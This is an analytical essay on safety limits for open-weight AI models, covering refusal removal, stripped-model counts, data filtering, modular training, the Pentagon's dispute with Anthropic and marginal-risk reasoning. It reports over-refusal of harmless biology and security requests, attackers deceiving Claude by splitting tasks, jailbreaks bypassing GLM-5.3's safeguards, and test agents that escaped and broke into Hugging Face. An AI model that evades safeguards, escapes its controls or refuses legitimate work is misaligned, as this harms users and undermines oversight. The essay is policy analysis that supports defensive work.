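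Some developers have since become more careful. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a fully open multilingual model, assumes that users can remove any refusals after release. The developers therefore removed the refusals from a copy of each candidate model, tested what the copy could do, and gave outside evaluators access to it. This is roughly what Casper and colleagues ask for, and it doesn't seem to require a company as large as OpenAI.

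### Z.ai's two releases

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, changed its practice within a few months. It published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting any results from safeguard tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, then tested the model itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones.

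Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3 in August. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. None of the ten developers in the earlier survey had reported a staged release.

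The precautions don't seem to have been very effective. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants compulsory testing, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. Regardless, someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the trained refusals, because screening and monitoring don't come with the weights.

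A developer can take safety more seriously than before and still publish a model that is easy to misuse. Anyone counting the developers who leave limits out has to decide how to classify such a company.

### How many stripped models there are

Other people remove limits on purpose, sometimes as a business. At the end of August, a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a version of GLM-5.3 without most of its refusals. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the startup promotes the model for security testing and other work that mainstream models decline. It seems to be targeting developers who find those models too cautious. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about biology and computer security.

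Even this startup told Wright that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. This startup has also made such a decision, though it forbids less than they do.

Most stripped models cost nothing to download. Hugging Face hosts thousands, though the published counts don't fit together very well:

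| Date | Models | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models labelled "abliterated" | NPR |
| Late 2025 | Some 7,000 | A search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" | Casper |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models labelled "abliterated" | NPR |
| July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Three labels, including both of these | Stokel-Walker |

The figures for 2024 and May 2026 come from NPR's report on models without guardrails. Stephen Casper, the lead author of the survey of developers, gave the 2025 figure in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. The July figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news site Transformer. That count used a wider set of labels than Casper's search but found a lower total, perhaps because the two counted in different ways or because Hugging Face had deleted some models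 in between. NPR used one label throughout, so its figures are the best guide to the trend, roughly a tenfold rise in two years.

Özcan and colleagues reported more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, so stripped models make up only about 3% of them at most.

The count also doesn't measure how many people use these models, or for what. One popular file could have more users than a thousand obscure ones. The same stripped model may appear several times, in versions for different computers, and many entries may be small models that couldn't help much with anything dangerous. The labels aren't fully reliable either. One uploader reported that a stripped version of GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own test. But the count also leaves out anyone who removes the refusals from a copy and keeps it private.

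Direct evidence of how people use stripped models is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on people's own computers and can work without the internet. NPR found several accounts on X whose owners said they had made pornography with them. It also cited a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. A novelist or security tester who uses a stripped model has little reason to announce it, so we can't tell from these examples what is typical.

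There is better evidence for image generators, because investigators can find the pictures even if they can't see anyone making them. In his talk, Casper cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, that offenders prefer open models for producing it. The models work offline, so no company can notice. Casper and colleagues also checked the documentation of image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Only two, FLUX and Wan2.x, had documentation that mentioned removing unsafe training data.

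### Why trained refusals are shallow

Trained refusals are shallow because post-training adds them after the model has gained its knowledge. Post-training changes how the model responds to a question about nerve gas, for example, but leaves its knowledge of chemistry mostly intact, so removing the refusals makes that knowledge available again.

In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether the model refused a request, as Stokel-Walker explains. Without that part, models became much more willing to answer. Knowledge of chemistry is hard to remove without damaging the model, because it has no single location and overlaps with everything else the model can do.

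Removing a model's refusals is now quick and cheap, and it appears to reduce the model's abilities very little. The Palo Alto startup advertises that GLM-5.3 reasons and programs just as well afterward. That is a sales claim, but it fits the explanation above. Stokel-Walker also reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

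People can weaken refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary retraining made a model's safety training less effective, often without standard tests detecting the change. A travel company that retrains a model on its old customer emails could unknowingly end up with a chatbot that refuses less often than the original.

This is why CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound. It measured how easily someone could misuse the model through cleverly worded requests alone, and a person who edits the weights doesn't need those. A good score on a refusal test is some evidence of how an open-weight model will respond to casual users, but very little evidence of what a determined user could do with it.

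### Filtering the training data

The most promising way to make a limit last is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Before pre-training, software removes documents about, for example, making a virus more infectious. A person who later removes the model's refusals gets a model that answers questions on the subject but has learned little about it.

The main evidence is the study by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and EleutherAI. Its multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model on material about biological threats.

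Researchers measure this kind of resistance in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. According to Casper, the best defences added after pre-training last a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. The filtered model could withstand thousands of steps.

Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the expense won't stop anyone. The need for suitable training material might, since somebody has to collect accurate texts on the subject that the developer removed. A trained virologist could probably do this, but an angry teenager probably couldn't. Researchers don't yet know how much of an obstacle this requirement is.

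Losing useful knowledge is a bigger drawback of filtering than the computing power it requires. The study's filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, and a model that has missed a lot of ordinary virology will be less useful to a doctor. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because developers may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through, and they may then have to retrain the model from the beginning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a paper from January 2026, explores filtering individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads, rather than whole documents.

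Filtering can fail in several ways.

- **A poor filter may do nothing.** OpenAI tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why it failed when the other study succeeded, because developers rarely publish how much they removed.
- **It works on some subjects and not on others.** The results are good for large areas of science. They are poor for simple habits, such as producing insults, and for narrow scientific topics.
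- **Some dangerous knowledge is also useful knowledge.** A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program knows most of what it needs to attack one. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and it is an awkward one, since much of the current worry about open-weight models concerns hacking.
- **Large models may need less material.** They tend to learn more from each example, so the few documents that slip through a filter could matter more as models grow.
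- **The user can supply what is missing.** In the same study, a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or paper that contained the answer.

The last of these may become the most serious, because many models can now search the web. Casper and colleagues offer one reason for hope. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, so a model that lacks background knowledge in a field may also be worse at searching it. As far as they know, nobody has tested this with large models.

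### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. One approach is unlearning, which is further training meant to erase the knowledge. In another, the developer simulates an attempt to retrain the model for harm, measures how well it worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attempt would work less well.

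In symbols, let *w* be the model's weights and *A*(*w*) the weights after the simulated attack. The developer looks for the *w* that makes

*E*(*w*) − *c* × *H*(*A*(*w*))

as small as possible. *E* measures the model's errors on ordinary tasks and *H* its errors on dangerous ones, while *c* sets how much the developer cares about the second compared with the first. The ideal model would make few errors on ordinary tasks, and many on dangerous ones even after the attack.

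The formula requires the developer to choose *A* in advance, but a real attacker can choose something else. Casper and colleagues write that each of these methods trains against only a narrow class of attacks. Someone can retrain a model with different data or at a different speed, delete some of its connections, or merge it with another model. Defences that seem strong against one approach have often failed against another.

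Published results tend to make defences look stronger than they are. Papers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for only several hundred training steps. These units differ because each step uses a batch of examples. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps would be 4,800 examples, so a claim of a few thousand could be accurate but 50,000 would be too high.

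Unlearning has done no better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile retraining, and that the way models are organised makes it hard to remove an ability once they have learned it. Unlearning seems to mostly hide knowledge, much as a refusal does.

When a defence withstands repeated retraining, the model usually loses much of its general knowledge and fluency. Few companies would want to publish such a model, which may be one reason none of the ten developers in the survey reported using these methods.

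A stranger proposal is to teach the model falsehoods, so that someone who asks for a dangerous procedure gets one that doesn't work. So far the false beliefs don't carry over reliably to new situations, and changing one belief can alter others that the developer wanted to keep.

Casper and colleagues think these defences could be improved, for example by running them during pre-training or against a wider range of attacks. But they also say that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, developers can at best make tampering too much trouble for most people.

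### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering withholds dangerous knowledge from everyone, including the vaccine laboratory that needs it. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but training a leading model even once is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for getting both versions from one training run, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM. The research was done by the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic.

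It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra artificial neurons, called a module, to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, the software mostly uses and updates the general weights.
3. When it trains on virology, the software uses both the general weights and the virology module to make predictions. But it updates the module more often, and sometimes freezes the general weights completely, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module.
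4. After training, the developer can delete the module, and most of the knowledge goes with it.

Roland and colleagues first tried this on two million short children's stories sorted into 48 topics, such as aliens. They used a very small model and gave each of four topics its own module. When they deleted a topic's module, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never seen stories on that topic.

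In the next, more realistic test, they trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting the modules removed these abilities nearly as well as filtering the training data did, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The researchers then retrained the models on harmful data to bring the knowledge back. It was hard to restore in the modular and filtered models, but a model treated with an unlearning method recovered almost all of it.

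Comparing five combinations of subjects took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. Four modules that can each be on or off allow 16 combinations, so GRAM could save even more runs.

GRAM may also cope better than filters with incomplete or wrong labels, which are unavoidable because nobody can label trillions of words correctly. To test this, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text and lets it in. GRAM trains on the paper with all the modules switched on, but the virology module still picks up more of it than the others do, so deleting that module removes much of what the model learned from the unlabelled papers. GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did in this test. However, the labels were removed at random, unlike real mistakes, which might include missing most of the dangerous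 papers in Finnish, for example. Roland and colleagues say they don't yet know how well GRAM handles such errors.

The rest of the evidence is also preliminary. The largest model in the study had 5 billion weights, while GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller counterpart to Z.ai's main model, has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The results improved with size when each model was compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects the researchers had removed. Roland and colleagues haven't worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions, which any chatbot has to do. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in the models it sells and isn't sure it ever will.

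For a hosted model, the provider could keep the complete version and switch on the virology module for approved laboratories. An open-weight developer would have to delete the module before publishing, because anyone who received the model could leave it on. The published model would then have about the same strengths and weaknesses as a filtered one, and a user could still give it a virology textbook. The developer would also have to guard the complete version, because one leaked copy would make the deletion useless.

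Filtering and GRAM both have to begin before pre-training, so they cannot be applied to models that are already public. They also need a developer that wants to use them. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies currently have little incentive to build strong safeguards for open-weight models. The company pays for the work and gets a model with less knowledge. A user who wants the missing knowledge may not even need to retrain anything if another developer has published a similar model that still has it.

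## Whether limits send users to other developers

Retraining a model takes some skill, so a user who runs into a limit may find it easier to take the request to another developer. If enough users do this, the limit mostly shifts harm to other developers' models. Whether users switch depends a good deal on who they are, since a government department can negotiate with a developer for months, while a security team responding to an attack has only hours.

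### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The best-documented case of limits sending a user to other developers involves the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human involvement.

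In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised those concerns.

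He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and bar it from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

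Amodei refused on 26 February, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. He didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle, but thought current models too unreliable to choose targets on their own. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider if it wanted to.

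The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*).

### Similar limits on other terms

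If Altman was right, the Pentagon had rejected one company's limits and accepted them from another on the same day. Kahn found it unclear how OpenAI could both keep the limits and allow "any lawful purpose".

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The published contract wording is narrower. It forbids the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) points out that existing policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that Altman's announcement was less strict than Anthropic's limit.

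The original wording on surveillance relied on existing law, which Amodei considered inadequate. But on 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. That deals with his main example. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its models.

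OpenAI argues, with some justification, that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud behind its own filters, with security-cleared staff involved, and doesn't put the models on equipment in the field, where a weapon might need them.

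The Pentagon's next large deal had looser limits. In April, Google agreed to allow "all lawful use" and to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes more of the reported wording.

| Developer | Limit on surveillance of Americans | Limit on autonomous weapons | What the developer can do about a breach |
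|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the break | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Object or sue; it has no technical means |
| OpenAI | No deliberate domestic surveillance, even with bought data | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a person | Block requests with its own filters, or end the contract |
| Google, as reported | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | The same wording | Very little; it has no right to veto lawful decisions |

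The Pentagon first went to a rival of Anthropic with similar limits, stronger in enforcement and weaker on weapons, and later added suppliers who seem to have asked for less. It mainly gained the final say. Bloomberg's source said that the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic had included some of the company's wording, but that Anthropic thought the Pentagon could still set the restrictions aside whenever it judged that necessary.

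Outsiders can't check much of this. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms of these agreements beyond "lawful operational use". She also cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way. If so, the Pentagon was using its deals with other companies to bargain with Anthropic, and a developer deciding whether to keep a limit has to expect the same from any large customer.

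The Pentagon was also slow to leave, taking seven months even though it had every reason to hurry. It was still using Claude in April. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete. The Korean news site iNews24, relaying a BBC report, wrote that the Pentagon stopped in October, about two months late, because so many of its systems had Claude built in. A person with a chatbot subscription can change provider much faster.

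### What the courts decided

A customer that dislikes a limit can buy from another developer. The Pentagon also punished its supplier, Anthropic, which challenged the punishment in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, and that nobody had shown any reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She struck down the supply chain label, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. But she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so the ruling did not require it to become Anthropic's customer again.

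Hegseth had applied a second label under a separate 2018 law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), they took seriously the possibility that a heavily restricted model would shut down during a military operation.

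The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* puts the government's case more simply, arguing that a company may refuse the Pentagon's business but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That worry is reasonable for any supplier, but OpenAI's filters give the company more practical power to interrupt the Pentagon's work than Anthropic ever had.

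Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the ruling might force Anthropic's replacement to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label. If she is right, the limits in OpenAI's contract may last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them, and the next supplier may not ask for any. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

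Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million in the dispute, which Kahn considered a modest loss for a company then expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year. But Anthropic told the appeals court that the label had cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Defenders who can't wait

Limits also divert people they were not meant to stop. When OpenAI's escaped test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face staff wanted AI to work out what the agents had done, which passwords they had touched and which of their actions were decoys.

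The hosted models refused because the material included real attack commands and working exploit code, which the providers' filters couldn't distinguish from an attacker's requests. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also meant it didn't have to send the stolen passwords to an outside provider.

Hugging Face didn't treat this as a reason to drop safeguards, and said it was passing its feedback to the providers. That was fair in its own case, because although the filters delayed it somewhat at a bad moment, it had a good substitute and staff who knew how to run it.

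A smaller company might not have the hardware to run GLM-5.2. One reader who commented on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be useful to firms without a powerful server. Another replied that four desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2, which is cheap for a software company but probably too expensive for a dentist's surgery.

Users can also switch to another developer's model only if it is legal to use. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help. He accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws, but thinks policymakers should consider a model's purpose before its country of origin.

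A user who is wrongly blocked can also complain to the provider instead of leaving. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused to answer some of its questions. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic worked with the agency and other partners to fix the problem, and nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with the result. Complaining works when the provider responds and the user can wait a week for an answer.

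### Where attackers go

Attackers leave much less evidence of their choices. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about attackers who use cheap open models and others who buy resold access to hosted ones. The first group has left the hosted providers altogether. It isn't clear how large each group is, but the existence of a black market suggests that some attackers still find hosted models worth paying for.

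Developers publish reports on the misuse they find, but a company that bans an account usually can't tell what the person behind it does next, so the reports are better evidence of what attackers do before a ban. In November 2025, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The group pretended to be doing legitimate security tests and split its attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Hackers with a government behind them could certainly have run an open-weight model that would not refuse, but they apparently thought a better model was worth the trouble of deceiving it.

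OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes groups that used several companies' models in the same operation. One, a Russian propaganda network that OpenAI had already acted against, came back and had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for another company's video generator. Such users may give each job to whichever model will do it, and return to the first provider under new names, rather than simply switch developers.

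Both reports are about a year old, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then. An attacker who preferred to trick Claude in 2025 might use an open-weight model instead today.

### How much harm a limit prevents

A simple formula makes the argument about diversion easier to test. Suppose a limit blocks some people who would have used a model to do harm. A share *d* of them switch to a substitute that is *r* times as effective for their purpose, and the others give up. The harm that still happens is *d* × *r* of the original amount, so the limit prevents

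1 − *d* × *r*

of it.

If 80% switch to a substitute that is 60% as effective, *d* × *r* is 0.48 and the limit prevents 52% of the harm. If 95% switch to one that is 90% as effective, the limit prevents only 14.5%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity, but they show that a limit can be useful even when most people switch, if the substitute is clearly worse.

Both quantities vary with the user and the task. An angry teenager may not know that stripped models exist, so *d* is low. Almost any model can write a scam email, so *r* is close to 1. For finding new flaws in software, *r* is probably well below 1 when a leading closed model first gains this ability, and rises as open-weight models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that catching up takes four to seven months. A limit on a new hacking ability may therefore prevent a good deal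 of harm in its first few months but little a year later.

The formula leaves out the harm from blocking defenders. If the blocked attackers would have done 100 units of harm and the wrongly blocked defenders would have prevented 10, the benefit of the limit falls from 52 units to 42 in the first example, and from 14.5 to 4.5 in the second. Defenders can also switch to another developer, which reduces this harm. Hugging Face did, and lost only some time. An easily available substitute makes a limit less effective against attackers but also less of a burden on everyone else, which people on both sides of the argument tend to forget.

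A provider also can no longer monitor the users who leave. Suppose that without the limit they would have stayed, and the provider's monitoring would have stopped 20 of the 100 units. The result with the limit should then be compared with the 80 units that would have happened without it. In the first example, 48 units happen on the unmonitored substitute, so the limit still prevents 32. In the second, 85.5 units happen there, so the limit adds 5.5, even before counting the defenders.

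That result supports Joshua Saxe's preference for open access with close monitoring, but only if nearly everyone switches and the substitute is nearly as good. It also assumes that the provider learns nothing from refusing a request. In practice, someone who asks six times for help with a nerve agent draws the provider's attention, and the provider can act on that even if he later switches to another developer.

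### "If I don't, someone else will"

Developers can also use diversion as an excuse, arguing that publishing a dangerous model isn't wrong, because somebody else is about to publish one like it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who justifies taking a job developing chemical and biological weapons by saying that another scientist would otherwise take it.

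Glover separated this from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter, which he answered with a story. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The bandits later have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that we should count tiny harms as fractions of the whole. A developer whose model makes a million people very slightly easier to defraud can't ignore the total harm, even though each victim's share is small.

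The bean example doesn't refute the scientist's excuse, because in his case the total harm really is the same whether or not he takes the job. Glover was willing to accept the excuse when that is true, but he thought people should look harder at the side effects, including how one person's refusal influences others.

The Pentagon case had side effects at other developers. Kahn reports that many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Amodei's position, and employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the appeal. OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance within days of taking the contract. Nobody can show that Anthropic's refusal caused the change, but the public argument about it probably helped. A developer that expected OpenAI to sign anyway would have been right, but might have overlooked how a refusal could affect the contract's terms.

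Other philosophers deny that results settle the matter. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered work on them. If George declines, a keener man will take the job and advance the research faster. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the important point that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other man's.

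Amodei's statement reads more like George's refusal than a forecast. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, but also offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Someone whose only aim was to keep AI out of autonomous weapons would be unlikely to make that offer. Glover recognized the danger in Williams' position, which is that a person may avoid doing wrong himself while others suffer the consequences.

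Derek Parfit raised a different problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would have done wrong. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference on its own.

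This applies to developers. If five companies each publish a dangerous model because the other four will, each can use that excuse, and all five models are available. Parfit's answer is less helpful to a company that wants all five to stop but can't persuade the others. It may still be wrong for that company to publish its model, but whether abstaining does any good again depends on *d* and *r*.

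### What developers promise to do about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written versions of this argument into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has really happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

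Under the formula, the condition about overall risk holds only if nearly everyone whom OpenAI's safeguards stop would switch to a substitute that is nearly as good. The release of one unrestricted model isn't enough to show this, because casual users may never hear of it. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, at a time when it is losing customers to that model.

The promise to stay more protective would prevent a race to the bottom if every developer made it, since no company could then become less protective than the rest. It works less well when some developers have no such policy. An open-weight model has few working safeguards after someone has stripped it, so a company could loosen its own limits a lot and still be "more protective" than that model.

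Anthropic's policy has moved further. In 2023 it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to admit how dangerous the situation was and to press the American government for regulation. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone.

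That was the same month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, knowing that others would accept them. The two decisions can be consistent. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing two uses of Claude, but it stayed at the front of the industry, where it could still influence other companies' behavior. If it had paused, it might have lost that position and left less careful companies in the lead, much as George's refusal would have given the laboratory a keener chemist. But every leading developer can say the same about its rivals, and a company that is sure it is the most careful has a strong interest in believing so.

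## How much danger an unrestricted model adds

The excuse that someone else will publish a similar model anyway is partly a claim about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other means already allow. If a model without safety limits explains how to pick a lock, it adds almost no risk, because books and online videos already explain it. But a model that helps someone grow a virus after repeated failures could add a great deal of risk, even if it is useless for everything else.

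Marginal risk is the expected harm with a model's release minus the expected harm without it. Only one of the two ever happens, so the other is always partly a guess. To make these estimates more careful, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a series of steps in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask researchers to name a specific threat, establish how bad it already is and which defences exist, show what open models add, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. They concluded that research at the time was insufficient to say how much risk open models added.

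### What to compare a release with

How much danger an unrestricted model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Andrew Yoon got instructions for making poliovirus from a Chinese model whose safety limits had been removed. The instructions may have included things he would have struggled to find in a library, but nothing he couldn't also have got from an older open-weight model. The comparison with the library measures what AI has added, and the comparison with the older model measures what this release added.

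A hosted model counts toward the baseline only to the extent that attackers can misuse it. The simple tricks that Fasano and colleagues used to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed on Claude, so GLM-5.3 can still add danger even though an equally capable Claude model exists.

Next, testers have to compare what the models can do. In a fair test, every model gets the same dangerous tasks and the tools an attacker would have, and the testers remove the refusals from any model whose weights are public.

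The danger a model adds also depends on who gains from it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, breaks the risk into stages: the number of people with the means and the intent, their chances of technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. A model can help a lot at one stage and not at all at another.

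Suppose, for illustration, that 10 experts and 1,000 novices each attempt one attack. Each expert has a 5% chance of success and each novice a 0.01% chance, so the expected number of successes is 0.5 for the experts and 0.1 for the novices. A new model then raises the experts' chance to 5.5% and the novices' to 0.1%. This adds 0.05 expected successes among the experts and 0.9 among the novices. Novices therefore account for nearly all of the added risk, even though each still has a 99.9% chance of failing.

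The largest open-weight models may be out of reach for most novices, however. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that running and retraining these models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

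This is probably right about retraining, but an attacker who only wants to use a large model can rent it from a hosting company. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, against $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who simply asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task. A hosting company could still notice such a customer if it monitored how its models were used.

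### Small increases that add up

Measuring each release against the models already available can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than a tenth of its current level, and the chance starts at 1%. The first model raises it to 1.1%. Because that model is now public, the next developer measures from 1.1% and may raise the chance to 1.21%. After 12 such releases the chance is about 3.1%, and after 24 it is about 9.8%, even though every developer followed the rule.

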